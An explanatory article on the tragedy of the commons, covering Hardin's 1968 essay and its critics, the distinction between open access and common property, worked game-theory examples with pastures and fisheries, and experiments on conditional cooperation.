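# The tragedy of the commons: why self-interest ruins shared resources, and how penalties, property, rules and changed motives try to stop it

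## What is the tragedy of the commons?

The tragedy of the commons occurs when people who share a limited resource, each acting sensibly for their own benefit, use so much of it that they all end up worse off. Overfished seas, drained aquifers and jammed roads are the usual examples. The phrase comes from the title of an essay that the American ecologist Garrett Hardin published in the journal *Science* in December 1968. By the essay's fiftieth anniversary, other writers had cited it more than 38,000 times, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The tragedy of the ‘Tragedy of the Commons’* (2019). Most people who use the phrase today mean something narrower than Hardin did. His main aim was to show that people should lose the freedom to have as many children as they like.

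### Hardin's herdsman

Hardin asked his readers to picture a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps all the money when he sells the animal, so Hardin put the gain at nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that the other herds need. Hardin put that damage at −1, but everybody who uses the pasture shares it, so the herdsman bears only a fraction. With ten equal herds, he gains about 1, loses about 0.1, and adds the animal. The same reasoning leads him to keep adding animals, and everyone else does the same. The passage ends with the line "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, think it is probably the most quoted passage of the essay.

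The arithmetic is rough because it sets no point at which the herdsman stops adding animals. A real herdsman would stop once an extra animal could no longer find enough to eat to be worth selling. But the arithmetic does show why foresight doesn't help. A herdsman who foresees the ruin and holds back alone gives up the whole +1 and spares himself only a tenth of the damage. In a later encyclopedia entry, also titled *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin explained that he chose the word "tragedy" because the ruin is inevitable.

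Pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into a shared resource instead of taking something out. A factory owner beside a river can pay to clean the factory's waste water or dump it untreated. The owner would pay the full price of cleaning but would bear only a share of the damage from dumping, because everyone else on the river would bear the rest. Every other owner on the bank faces the same choice, so the river ends up foul for all of them. Hardin applied this reasoning to sewage, exhaust fumes and pesticides, and even to unwanted music in shops and other public places.

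### The idea before 1968

The idea is older than Hardin. In *Politics*, Aristotle argued against Plato's proposal that people should hold wives, children and property in common. One of his objections was that whatever belongs to the most people gets the least care, since everyone thinks first of their own. Aristotle was describing neglect and Hardin overuse, but both happen because the person who does the work, or the damage, feels only a small part of the result.

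*The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) collects many later versions. Walter Blith, an English writer on livestock, complained in 1652 that on unlimited commons every man puts out as many animals as he can get. He said the overstockers lost too, because every four or five years a rot among the sheep wiped out all they had gained at their neighbours' expense. He reckoned that a pasture worth three hundred pounds in common would be worth nearly a thousand if it were private. Blith was campaigning for enclosure, the conversion of common fields into private ones, so his figures deserve some suspicion. Defenders of the common fields replied that established rules already limited who could graze what.

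Hardin took his cattle example from William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, who lectured on population in 1832 and published the lectures the next year. Lloyd was trying to repair an argument by Thomas Malthus, who had claimed in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Malthus thought passion led people to go on having children even if hunger lay ahead, but Lloyd thought perfectly prudent people would do the same.

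If two people work together and split the proceeds, whichever of them works harder gets half of what the extra effort brings, and so has half the reason to make it. If they share a purse, each will spend a guinea with as little thought as he would give to half a guinea of his own. As the number of partners grows, the motive to work or save shrinks, until in a large enough group it disappears. The same happens with cattle on a common, since most of the grass that one man's extra cow eats would have gone to other people's cows. Lloyd argued that it also happens with children, who grow up to look for work in a labour market open to all comers, so their parents feel very little of the crowding they add to. He concluded that overpopulation does not prove that people are imprudent, and that the fault may lie in "the constitution of the society" around them.

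That is the heart of the idea, and Lloyd put it with more care than Hardin, who dismissed him as a mathematical amateur.

Economists reached the same idea again in the 1950s by studying fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that what people call overfishing is a sign that the sea yields no rent, meaning no surplus above the cost of catching the fish. Any surplus attracts more boats, which use it up. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Gordon and another economist, Scott, usually get the credit for first stating the modern theory, and that Hardin mentions neither.

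Banner thinks everybody cites Hardin because of how the paper is written. Hardin explains the commons in five short paragraphs, with no technical vocabulary and no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting one. Above all, Hardin gave a familiar problem a name.

### What the essay was for

Hardin wrote the first version as his address as retiring president of the Pacific division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled that he had begun by assuming, with Adam Smith, that people's separate self-interested decisions add up to the best result for the population. He wrote six drafts without being satisfied, found that he agreed more with Lloyd, and rewrote the piece around the overgrazed pasture.

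The subtitle of Hardin's printed essay begins, "The population problem has no technical solution". Hardin defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values. He thought that better crops, for example, could not solve the problem, because a finite world can feed only a finite number of people, and higher yields only delay the day when growth must stop. He also thought that parents would never stop this growth by themselves, since the welfare state pays part of the cost of raising their children. If the children of improvident parents starved, he wrote, the public would have no interest in controlling births. Banner thinks that Lloyd would have agreed and gone further. In Lloyd's account, parents escape the burden of crowding with or without a welfare state.

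Hardin therefore denied that families have a right to decide their own size, a right that the United Nations had inferred from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Instead, he proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which he later illustrated with bank robbery. A person might like to rob banks but does not want anyone else to, so most people agree to laws that forbid it for everyone.

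Hardin listed more options for other commons. The government could sell an overcrowded national park to private owners, or keep it public and limit entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. Hardin thought all of these objectionable, but believed that refusing to choose one meant accepting the park's destruction. Air and rivers are hard to fence, so against pollution he wanted laws, or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. Frischmann and colleagues remark that he never considered a market remedy for births, such as giving every adult a transferable right to one child, though he was willing to have land sold.

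Hardin rejected appeals to conscience as a solution. He thought they make people anxious in the short run and breed conscience out of the population in the long run, though the biology behind the second claim is disputable.

Hardin's argument about population has not held up well. On the essay's anniversary, the director of the population centre at the University of Colorado Boulder argued that he was mistaken. Other critics object that he ignored the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that has come with rising incomes in many countries, mostly without compulsion. If parents choose to have smaller families, births are a poor example of the herdsman's problem. *Population Growth and the Governance of Complex Institutions*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, describes his message as a call for authoritarian population control that left older counter-arguments unanswered.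 Hardin also publicly supported eugenics, an end to foreign aid and limits on immigration. The Southern Poverty Law Center, in *Garrett Hardin*, accuses him of bringing nativist ideas about race into American environmentalism. In a 1997 interview he called a multiethnic society "insanity".

The herdsman's calculation does not depend on any of this, and readers soon separated the two. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor, reprinted the essay in a 1975 collection as a case for private property. Banner found that Ackerman's introduction to it does not mention overpopulation. Economists mostly ignored the essay for a decade, then cited it for the phrase "tragedy of the commons".

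### Open access and common property

Hardin's use of the word "commons" caused a different kind of trouble, because it ran together three things that need separate names.

A **common-pool resource** is one that is hard to stop people from using, and each person's use leaves less for others. An example is the groundwater under a row of houses that each have a well. Nobody can easily stop a neighbour from pumping, and every bucket leaves less for the rest. A weather forecast is different, since any number of people can use it without using it up. The term describes only the resource, not who may use it or under what rules.

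A resource is **open access** if anyone may use it and no rule limits how much they take, as with blackberries along a public road. **Common property** is a resource owned by a defined group that can exclude outsiders and set rules for its members. The garden behind a block of flats is common property if only the residents have keys and they decide together who plants what.

The pasture in Hardin's story is open to all, or "open access", but he drew his conclusion about commons in general. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop objected in 1975 that economists as a profession were making this mistake. They were treating common property as if it were open to everyone, although institutions based on it had been useful in managing natural resources since prehistory. Frischmann and colleagues think Hardin confused a resource with the way people govern it, and open access with shared ownership.

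The remedy depends on what causes the ruin. If sharing itself is the cause, the pasture needs a single owner or a government. If the cause is the lack of any limit, the herders could perhaps keep strangers out, agree on a number of animals each, and go on sharing. Many historical village commons had such rules.

In 1998 Hardin wrote that, to judge by his critics, the most serious mistake in his essay was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". He now held that ruin is inevitable on an unmanaged commons, while a managed one may work or fail. The concession was partial, because he still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, which leaves no obvious place for herders who run their own pasture.

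### The language of the problem

The remaining terms come from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One example, a restaurant bill, is enough to explain them.

Ten friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally face the same incentive as people sharing Lloyd's common purse. Each can order a plain dish or one that costs 30 more but is worth only 10 more to them. Nobody eating alone would order the expensive dish. But when the bill is split, the extra 30 is spread over ten people, so anyone who orders it pays 3 more for something worth 10 more and comes out 7 ahead.

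The other 27 falls on the rest of the table. This is an **externality**, a cost or benefit that someone's act has for other people. Externalities can be pleasant, like a neighbour's well-kept front garden. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the first systematic account of them in 1920.

Ordering the expensive dish is a **dominant strategy**, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. It leaves the diner 7 better off whether the other nine order the plain dish or the expensive one. So all ten order the expensive dish, and the table reaches a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. A diner who switched back to the plain dish would save 3 but give up 10. A Nash equilibrium can also exist without dominant strategies. Driving on the left is one in Britain because anyone who changed sides alone would risk a crash, but it is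 the best choice only because everyone else does it.

The **social optimum** is the set of choices that gives the group the largest total payoff, and here it is ten plain dishes. In the equilibrium, everybody orders the expensive dish, so each diner pays 30 more for food worth 10 more and is 20 worse off than if all had ordered plain dishes. The table loses 200 in total. Economists call a situation like this a **social dilemma**, because choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off than if they had all held back.

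Suppose the friends see the problem and agree to order the cheaper dish. Nine do, but the tenth orders the expensive one, comes out 7 ahead and costs each of the others 3. The tenth friend is a **free rider**, someone who benefits from other people's restraint or contributions without matching them.

Hardin's herdsman is in much the same position as the tenth diner, except that the damage done by each added animal depends on how many are already on the pasture. Each one leaves less grass for the others, whereas the restaurant charges the same price for the tenth expensive dish as for the first.

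## Why does each user's best choice leave all of them worse off?

Five herders share a pasture, and each animal earns its owner a profit of 120 minus the total number of animals grazing. With 10 animals, each earns 110. With 50, they compete for food and each earns 70. With 120, the profit is zero. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but most of what follows would hold on any pasture where animals get thinner as the herd grows.

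### The best herd and the actual one

The pasture's total yield is the number of animals times the value of each. Because these two numbers always add up to 120, their product is largest when they are equal. The best herd is therefore 60 animals worth 60 each, or 3,600 in all. If the herders split the herd evenly, each keeps 12 animals and earns 720.

Now one of the herders considers adding a thirteenth animal. It would bring in 59, because the total would rise to 61. It would also lower the value of each of the herder's other twelve animals by 1, leaving a gain of 47. The other four herders would lose 12 each, or 48 in total. The new animal would do 60 worth of damage to the existing animals and be worth only 59 itself, but its owner would still gain because four-fifths of the damage would fall on the other herders.

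The herder wouldn't stop at thirteen animals. Suppose the other four own S animals between them. A herder with x animals then earns x × (120 − S − x). The two factors always add up to 120 − S, so their product is largest when they are equal, which makes the best x half of 120 − S. Game theorists call this a **best reply**, the best choice given what the others are doing. If the other four keep 12 animals each, S is 48 and the best reply is 36 animals. The herder would then earn 1,296, and each of the others' earnings would fall from 720 to 432.

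The other four herders can do the same calculation. In a Nash equilibrium, each herder's herd size is the best reply to the other four. If every herder has x animals, x must be half of 120 − 4x, so x = 20. The pasture then carries 100 animals worth 20 each. Every herder earns 400 and the group earns 2,000, a little over half of the most it could have earned.

No herder can fix this alone. One who cut back to 19 animals would raise the value of every animal to 21 but earn 399, which is 1 less than before. The other four would each earn 420, a combined gain of 80. Adding a twenty-first animal would also leave the herder with 399, so each of them stays at 20.

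### Larger groups

The best-reply rule implies that in equilibrium, the number of animals each herder owns equals the value of one animal (both are 20 in the example). With n herders, each therefore owns 120/(n + 1) animals, and the pasture carries 120n/(n + 1) in all.

| Herders | Animals on the pasture | Worth of each animal | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
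| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 |
| 23 | 115 | 5 | 575 |
| 119 | 119 | 1 | 119 |

A lone herder chooses the best herd size because all the damage from an extra animal falls on the herder's own stock. Two herders already keep too many animals, though together they lose only a ninth of the possible surplus. With 119 herders, each keeps a single animal worth 1.

The same result holds even if the value of an animal does not fall in a straight line as the herd grows. Dasgupta (2005), in *Common Property Resources*, derived the equilibrium for a pasture of dairy cows with any pattern of diminishing returns. The herders add cows until the price of a cow equals a weighted average of the milk the average cow gives and the extra milk the whole pasture would give with one more cow. With N herders, the weights are (N − 1)/N and 1/N. A single herder therefore considers only the extra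 milk, which is what matters to the group. With a hundred herders, each gives the extra milk a weight of 1 per cent and the average cow's milk a weight of 99 per cent. As the number of herders grows without limit, they add cows until the average cow only just covers her cost and no surplus is left, as Gordon found for open-access fisheries. Five herders who can keep strangers out but have no other rules do badly, though they keep some of the surplus.

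The result also depends on each herder treating the others' herds as fixed. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) modelled a commons in which each of two users takes a third of the resource in equilibrium and a quarter at the optimum. Two herders on the pasture would take the same fractions of 120, keeping 40 animals each when 30 would be best. The paper then supposed that a coordinator leads each user to believe that the other will match whatever they take. On the five-herder pasture, a herder who believed this would expect a herd of x to mean 5x animals in all, and would choose 12 to maximise x × (120 − 5x).

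If all five herders held this belief, each would keep 12 animals and see nothing to contradict it. The belief would still be false, because a herder who tried 36 animals would find that the others had stayed at 12. In the ordinary equilibrium, the herders overstock even though none of them is mistaken about anything.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the commons as a **prisoner's dilemma**, after a story retold in *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002). Police hold two suspects. If neither informs on the other, both get light sentences, and if both inform, both get long ones. If only one informs, the informer goes free or nearly free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and both get long sentences. More generally, a prisoner's dilemma is a game in which everyone has a dominant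 strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do, and all end up worse off by using it than if no one had.

If the five herders can choose only between 12 animals and 20, the pasture is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. A herder's earnings then depend on how many of the other four choose 20.

| Other herders who keep 20 | Earnings from keeping 12 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
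| 0 | 720 | 1,040 |
| 1 | 624 | 880 |
| 2 | 528 | 720 |
| 3 | 432 | 560 |
| 4 | 336 | 400 |

Keeping 20 pays better on every row, so it is dominant. All five choose it and earn 400 when they could have had 720.

Once herders can keep any number of animals, no single number is best whatever the others do. A herder's best reply is 36 animals if the others have 48 between them, 20 if they have 80, and none if they have 120. Dasgupta therefore says that a shared pasture is not a prisoner's dilemma.

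A herder who is free to choose any number of animals keeps more when the others hold back and fewer when they don't, so choosing first is an advantage. Suppose one of five herders arrives first with 60 animals and will not remove any. The other four then do best by keeping 12 each. Each animal is worth 12, so the first herder earns 720 and the others earn 144 each. In the version with two choices, going first gives no advantage because everyone keeps 20 regardless.

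The two versions do agree that a promise isn't enough. Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with a game of coordination. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Once they have settled on a concert, neither gains by going to the other one alone. Herders who settle on 12 animals each do gain by breaking the agreement, and the one who breaks it gains most when everybody else keeps it. (Some commons may be more like the concert, if the users would rather match each other's restraint than exploit it.)

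### Hardin's own sums

In 1982 Dasgupta wrote that it would be hard to find a passage as short and famous as Hardin's story of the herdsmen with "as many errors". His main complaint was that the herdsmen add cattle without limit, although cattle cost money to keep.

Hardin's calculation goes wrong because it keeps the gain at +1 and the loss at −1 however many animals are already on the pasture. In the pasture example, the gain and the loss are nearly equal at 60 animals, where one more brings in 59 and does 60 of damage, of which its owner bears 12. At 100 animals, one more brings in 19 and does 100 of damage. Its owner would bear 20 of that, so the herder leaves it at home. Hardin's reasoning explains why the herd grows past its best size but not why it would go on growing.

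Dasgupta also argued that an overstocked pasture need not be ruined. How far the herd exceeds its best size depends on the price of meat or milk compared with the cost of rearing cattle, and he thought freedom in a commons might ruin nobody. He has since called grazing land a most unfortunate example, because villages usually do limit who can use it. The open sea and the atmosphere would have been better examples for Hardin to use.

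Diekert also tested the story by writing it as a game. Each herdsman has one cow and can add a second. If they all hold back, each gets 1. If one adds a cow, he gets nearly 2 and the others get slightly less than 1. If they all add one, the pasture fails and everybody gets 0. In Diekert's table, a herdsman who holds back while all the others add a cow still gets slightly less than 1. That is more than the 0 he would get by adding one too, so he would rather hold back, and everyone adding a cow is not a Nash equilibrium.

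This result comes from the way the table counts the other herdsmen. Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi (2021), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, noticed that the table treats them all as one player, so their many extra cows do no more harm than a single cow would. They counted each cow separately. For everyone to end up with 0 when all N herdsmen add a cow, each extra cow must lower every herdsman's payoff by 2/N.

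With ten herdsmen, each added cow reduces every herdsman's payoff by 0.2. A herdsman who holds back while the other nine each add a cow gets 1 − 1.8, or −0.8. If he adds one too, he gets 0. Adding a cow leaves him 0.8 better off whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is everyone overusing the pasture, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The correction is sound, but the dilemma depends on giving each herdsman only two options and on the damage not coming suddenly. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues accept that if extra cows do little harm up to some threshold and the pasture then collapses, a herdsman whose cow would cause the collapse prefers to hold back. Each herdsman then hopes that another will hold back instead. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues suspect that Diekert had this case in mind.

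Whether countries face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma matters for climate treaties. If they only had to coordinate, good communication would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need a government or some other third party to step in, or they need to expect a long future together and be patient enough to value it.

Game theory seems to have a role even when each user is too small to affect anyone else, although Diekert also thought that this left it no role under true open access. In *Harvesting the Commons*, Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016) study a game among a continuum of consumers, so many that no single one affects the others, and compare its equilibria with the harvest that would be best for all of them.

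### A fishery over time

The pasture example can show the herders getting poorer but not the pasture being ruined, because it assumes that grazing this year doesn't affect next year's grass. Showing ruin requires a resource that can shrink and recover.

Gordon came to this problem through fieldwork. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, went through his papers and found that he spent the summer of 1951 studying the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, Canada. The lobster catch there had not risen for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had gone up a good deal. His mathematical version, published in 1954, included a fish population that fishing reduces, but nothing in it changed over time. The biologist Milner Schaefer read Gordon's work and added his own growth equation in 1957, although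 textbooks often credit Gordon with borrowing it.

Schaefer used **logistic growth**. A small stock adds few fish because there are few to breed, and a stock near the maximum the sea can support adds few because there is little room left. Growth is fastest at half that maximum. Suppose the sea can support 1,000 tonnes of fish and the growth rate is 0.4. A stock of S tonnes then adds 0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000) tonnes a year, which is 64 tonnes for a stock of 200 and 100 tonnes for a stock of 500.

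Suppose also that one unit of fishing effort, say a boat working for a fixed number of days, catches a thousandth of the stock. Fish sell for 10 a tonne and a unit of effort costs 2. While the stock is still at 1,000 tonnes, a unit of effort lands a tonne and makes a profit of 8, so more boats come. The stock falls and each boat catches less, but boats keep arriving as long as there is any profit. They stop when the stock is down to 200 tonnes, because a unit of effort then lands only a fifth of a tonne, which just covers its cost. It takes 320 units of effort to land the 64 tonnes that this stock adds each year. The catch sells for 640, the same as the effort costs, so the boats make no profit.

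Suppose one owner controls the fishery. If the owner uses E units of effort every year, the stock settles at 1,000 − 2.5E, and the yearly profit works out to E × (320 − E)/40. This has the same form as the pasture's total yield, with 320 in place of 120, so profit is highest at half of 320, or 160 units of effort.

| | Stock | Effort | Yearly catch | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 200 | 320 | 64 | 0 |
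| Largest lasting catch | 500 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Largest lasting profit | 600 | 160 | 96 | 640 |

Under open access, fishers use twice as much effort as in the most profitable fishery and land a third less fish. The most profitable catch is smaller than the largest catch, because the last 4 tonnes sell for 40 but cost 80 to land.

An owner who took over the fishery when the stock was 200 tonnes would keep the boats in harbour until the stock recovered and then catch each year's growth. An impatient owner would let the stock recover less. If money could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, the best stock would be about 520 tonnes.

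Herders harm each other now by crowding, whereas each fishing boat harms everyone later by leaving fewer fish. Economists call the first harm a static externality and the second a dynamic one, a distinction set out in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*. Real fisheries can have both, since boats also get in each other's way.

### When the stock dies out

Under open access, the stock equals the cost of a unit of effort divided by the product of the price of fish and the fraction of the stock that the unit catches. Here the stock is 2/(10 × 0.001), or 200. If the price doubles, the stock falls to 100. If instead better gear lets each unit of effort catch four times as large a fraction, the stock falls to 50. If a unit of effort cost more than 10, nobody would fish and the stock would stay at 1,000.

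Dasgupta makes the same point with history, arguing that an open-access resource escapes ruin if it costs a lot to extract compared with what it is worth. Tropical rainforests were safe until the chainsaw came into use, and open-sea fisheries were safe until boats had the equipment to track schools of fish and trawl the sea bottom.

In this model the stock never dies out as long as fishing costs something, because the last few fish are always more expensive to catch than they are worth. It could die out if the fish swam in dense shoals that boats could find as easily when there were few fish as when there were many. If each unit of effort always landed 0.6 tonnes, worth 6, until the fish ran out, fishing would stay profitable and boats would keep coming. Above about 167 units of effort, they would catch more than 100 tonnes a year, which is more than the stock can ever replace, so it would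 shrink to nothing.

Some species also need a minimum population to breed successfully. If that minimum were 250 tonnes here, open access would push the stock below it on the way to 200, and the fish would then die out even if all fishing stopped.

### Fleets that compete over the years

Diekert shows that two equally efficient fleets with the sea to themselves can lose all of the surplus, whereas two herders on the pasture lose only a ninth of it. Suppose the fleets agree to keep the stock at its most profitable level. Each would then gain by fishing harder while the other held back, because either fleet can catch the fish that the other leaves in the water. Unless something enforces the agreement, such as a credible threat to retaliate, they fish the stock down to the point where neither makes a profit, which is again 200 tonnes with the numbers above. Their only profit is what they earned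 while the stock was falling.

Fleets with unequal costs do better than fleets with equal ones. If the second fleet's cost per unit of effort is 4 instead of 2, it breaks even at a stock of 400 and stops fishing there. The cheaper fleet has no reason to push the stock lower, but it can't let the stock rise, because its rival would come back. It holds the stock at 400, catches 96 tonnes a year and makes 480, against the 640 it would make with no rival. If a third fleet with a cost of 3 is waiting to come in, the cheapest fleet has to hold the stock at 300 and makes only 280. In Diekert's model, the profit disappears only as the number of fleets with different costs grows without limit.

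These results depend on the details of the game, and in some games the users don't overuse the resource. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, analysed games in which each user decides how much to take by looking only at the current state of the resource. They found an example in which the users take less than would be best for them as a group. In every equilibrium, though, the users earned less than they could have together, so this loss seems to be a more general feature of shared resources than overuse.

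### Several populations and one resource

Unlike a herder or a fleet acting alone, many users belong to countries or regions, and somebody else sets the rules for them. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several populations that live off one resource. People gradually switch to light or heavy use, whichever gives them the higher payoff. Light use restores the resource and heavy use depletes it.

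Even in a single population, rewarding light use when the resource is scarce may not stabilize it. Weitz and colleagues (2016), cited by Vahmian and Paarporn, found that some policies of this kind keep the resource at a steady level. Under others, it swings forever between plenty and near exhaustion, because people hold back when it is scarce and return to heavy use once it has recovered.

Vahmian and Paarporn then add more populations. One is "responsible", with a policy that would sustain the resource if no other population used it. The rest are "greedy", and in these heavy use always gives each user a higher payoff, so everyone ends up a heavy user. The leader of each greedy population chooses how heavy the use is. The leader's payoff is the population's rate of extraction times the level at which the resource settles, much as a herder's earnings are the size of the herd times the worth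 of an animal. In one special case the equilibrium formula is the same as the pasture's, and each of M greedy populations takes 1/(M + 1) of the total that would exhaust the resource.

There is one equilibrium in which all the greedy leaders choose the same rate and the resource survives. As their number grows, each leader's payoff shrinks towards nothing, as it does for the herders. How much of the resource remains depends on the responsible population. Suppose the resource is almost gone and most people in that population are using it lightly. If light use still gives them a higher payoff than heavy use, the resource settles at a positive level however many greedy populations there are. Otherwise, it dwindles to zero as more greedy populations join. In one example, where light use has a modest advantage, the resource settles at about 9 per cent of its full level.

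The resource only narrowly escapes ruin in that case, and the result depends on a generous assumption. With many greedy populations, their total extraction ends up equal to the most that the responsible population can restore. At that point the resource could settle anywhere between zero and the level the model gives, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume the highest. They also set aside a second group of equilibria, in which the other greedy populations already take more than the responsible one can restore. A leader who cuts back then can't save the resource and gains nothing, so everyone keeps extracting until it is gone.

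## Does the tragedy require greedy people?

The five herders overstock their pasture without being greedy in the everyday sense. Each wants the largest return from their own animals, whatever the money is for. A herder who gave every penny to a hospital would still keep 20 animals if the others each kept 20. Herders only need to leave their neighbours' losses out of their calculations for this to happen. The example also assumes they know exactly how much grazing the pasture can bear, which real herders rarely do.

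People can overuse a resource out of greed, fear or ignorance. Greed here means wanting to gain from other people's restraint, fear means worrying about being the only one who holds back, and ignorance means not knowing how much use the resource can withstand. When the five herders choose between 12 animals and 20, greed and fear both push them towards 20, so an observer can't tell which is at work.

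### A pasture with only fear

In the next example, two herders share a pasture, and each can hold back or overuse it. The first herder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second herder holds back | Second herder overuses |
|---|---|---|
| First herder holds back | 4 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| First herder overuses | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

A herder whose neighbour holds back earns 4 by also holding back and 3 by overusing, so he gains nothing by cheating. But a herder who holds back alone gets 1, the worst payoff in the table. Game theorists call this an **assurance game**. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both overuse. Unlike the friends who disagreed about Bach and Stravinsky, both herders prefer the same equilibrium, the one in which they hold back. Only the fear that the other will overuse can keep them from reaching it.

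A little fear that the other herder will overuse the pasture is not enough to make a herder overuse it too. If a herder thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back earns 1 + 3p on average and overusing earns 2 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. But doubt can lead to more doubt, because a herder who would happily hold back may overuse just from suspecting that the neighbour is nervous.

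Larger groups need more trust. Suppose five herders face the same payoffs, and a single overuser is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone who holds back. If a herder thinks each of the other four has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent, so the herder overuses.

### Are herders like prisoners?

In 2010 Daniel Cole and Peter Grossman argued that the situation of Hardin's herders is closer to this game than to the prisoner's dilemma. The two suspects can't communicate or make a deal because the police keep them apart, whereas herders can talk, bargain and make arrangements that change what each of them stands to earn. Cole and Grossman accepted that herders may still fail to agree, but argued that overusing the pasture need not be each herder's best choice whatever the others do.

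Talk alone doesn't get the herders that far, because each still gains by breaking a promise to keep 12 animals. The arrangement has to change the payoffs. Suppose a herder who breaks an agreement that the others are keeping loses help and goodwill worth 400. Cheating then earns 640 instead of 1,040, while keeping the agreement earns 720. The herders' prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, with two equilibria. In one, everyone keeps the agreement. In the other, the agreement has collapsed, nobody loses goodwill by overstocking, and everyone keeps 20 animals.

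That possibility helps with a puzzle raised in *Institutions and the Free Rider*, a paper on the assurance problem. The prisoner's dilemma helps explain how social institutions break down, but not why anyone would build them. People in an assurance game have a reason to build them, because they gain from anything that lets them count on one another.

Without trust, however, herders in an assurance game overuse the pasture just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Herders in both games would probably say they would cut back if everyone else did, but only those in the assurance game would mean it. Telling the two games apart requires finding out what people do once they know that others have held back.

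### What people do when others cooperate

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran a test of this kind with 44 students in Zurich. They used a **public goods game**, in which people add to a shared resource instead of taking from it. Each member of a group of four gets 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives, each ends up with 20. A member who gives nothing while the others give everything ends up with 44. In money terms, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

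The students first chose how much to give. Then they filled in a table with how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. A die roll determined which student's table would count in each group, and the other three gave what they had first chosen. Everyone played only once, so nobody could earn a reputation. A student who cared only about money would have written 0 in every row.

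Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, did that. Twenty-two, or half, gave more when the others gave more, and Fischbacher and colleagues call them **conditional cooperators**. Four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more.

So half the students played a prisoner's dilemma much as if it were an assurance game, though they contributed somewhat less than others did. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications involving more than 7,000 people and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common type and that free riding was frequent. Some of the apparent goodwill may be confusion. In two small experiments, people who knew that their partners were computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, seemed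 about as cooperative as people playing with other people.

The newest evidence comes from a much wider group than students. Armin Falk of the University of Bonn and three colleagues offered 101,123 people in 125 countries a choice between 100 dollars and 70 dollars, and published the results in *Science* as *Homo cooperans* (2026). If a person and an unknown partner from the same country both took 70, a climate charity would receive 400 dollars. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), 69 per cent took the smaller sum, but on average people expected only 47 per cent to do so. People underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany 86 per cent cooperated, while people there expected about 48 per cent.

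The charity got nothing unless both partners cooperated, so fear that their partner would not cooperate could have deterred people who wanted the donation. Someone who expected a 47 per cent chance of a cooperative partner would have had to value the donation at about 64 dollars to give up 30 dollars for it. The true chance was 69 per cent, at which a value of about 43 dollars would have been enough. Some of the 31 per cent who took the 100 dollars may therefore have been pessimists rather than free riders.

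The study is a weaker test of greed than a shared pasture. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on about half the sample, explains that the researchers would pay out in only one country, and there to only one participant in ten. With 114 countries in the draw, giving up 30 dollars cost less than 3 cents on average. Participants also couldn't profit from a partner's restraint, since the 100 dollars was the same whatever the partner did, whereas a free rider on the pasture earns more when the others hold back. The game also involved only two people, and Van Lange and Bergmann argue in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* that pairs often cooperate more easily than larger groups. Even in this mild version, cooperation ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to about 92 per cent in the most cooperative countries.

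### How cooperation decays

Conditional cooperators can still ruin a pasture if they share it with a free rider. Suppose one of the five herders always keeps 20 animals, and each of the other four keeps as many as the average of everyone else's herds the year before. The four begin with 12 each, and would stay at 12 if the fifth did the same. In the second year, each of them sees one herd of 20 and three of 12, and keeps 14. In the third year they keep 15.5 on average, and by the tenth more than 19. The free rider's earnings fall from 1,040 in the first year to close to 400, about the same as everybody else's.

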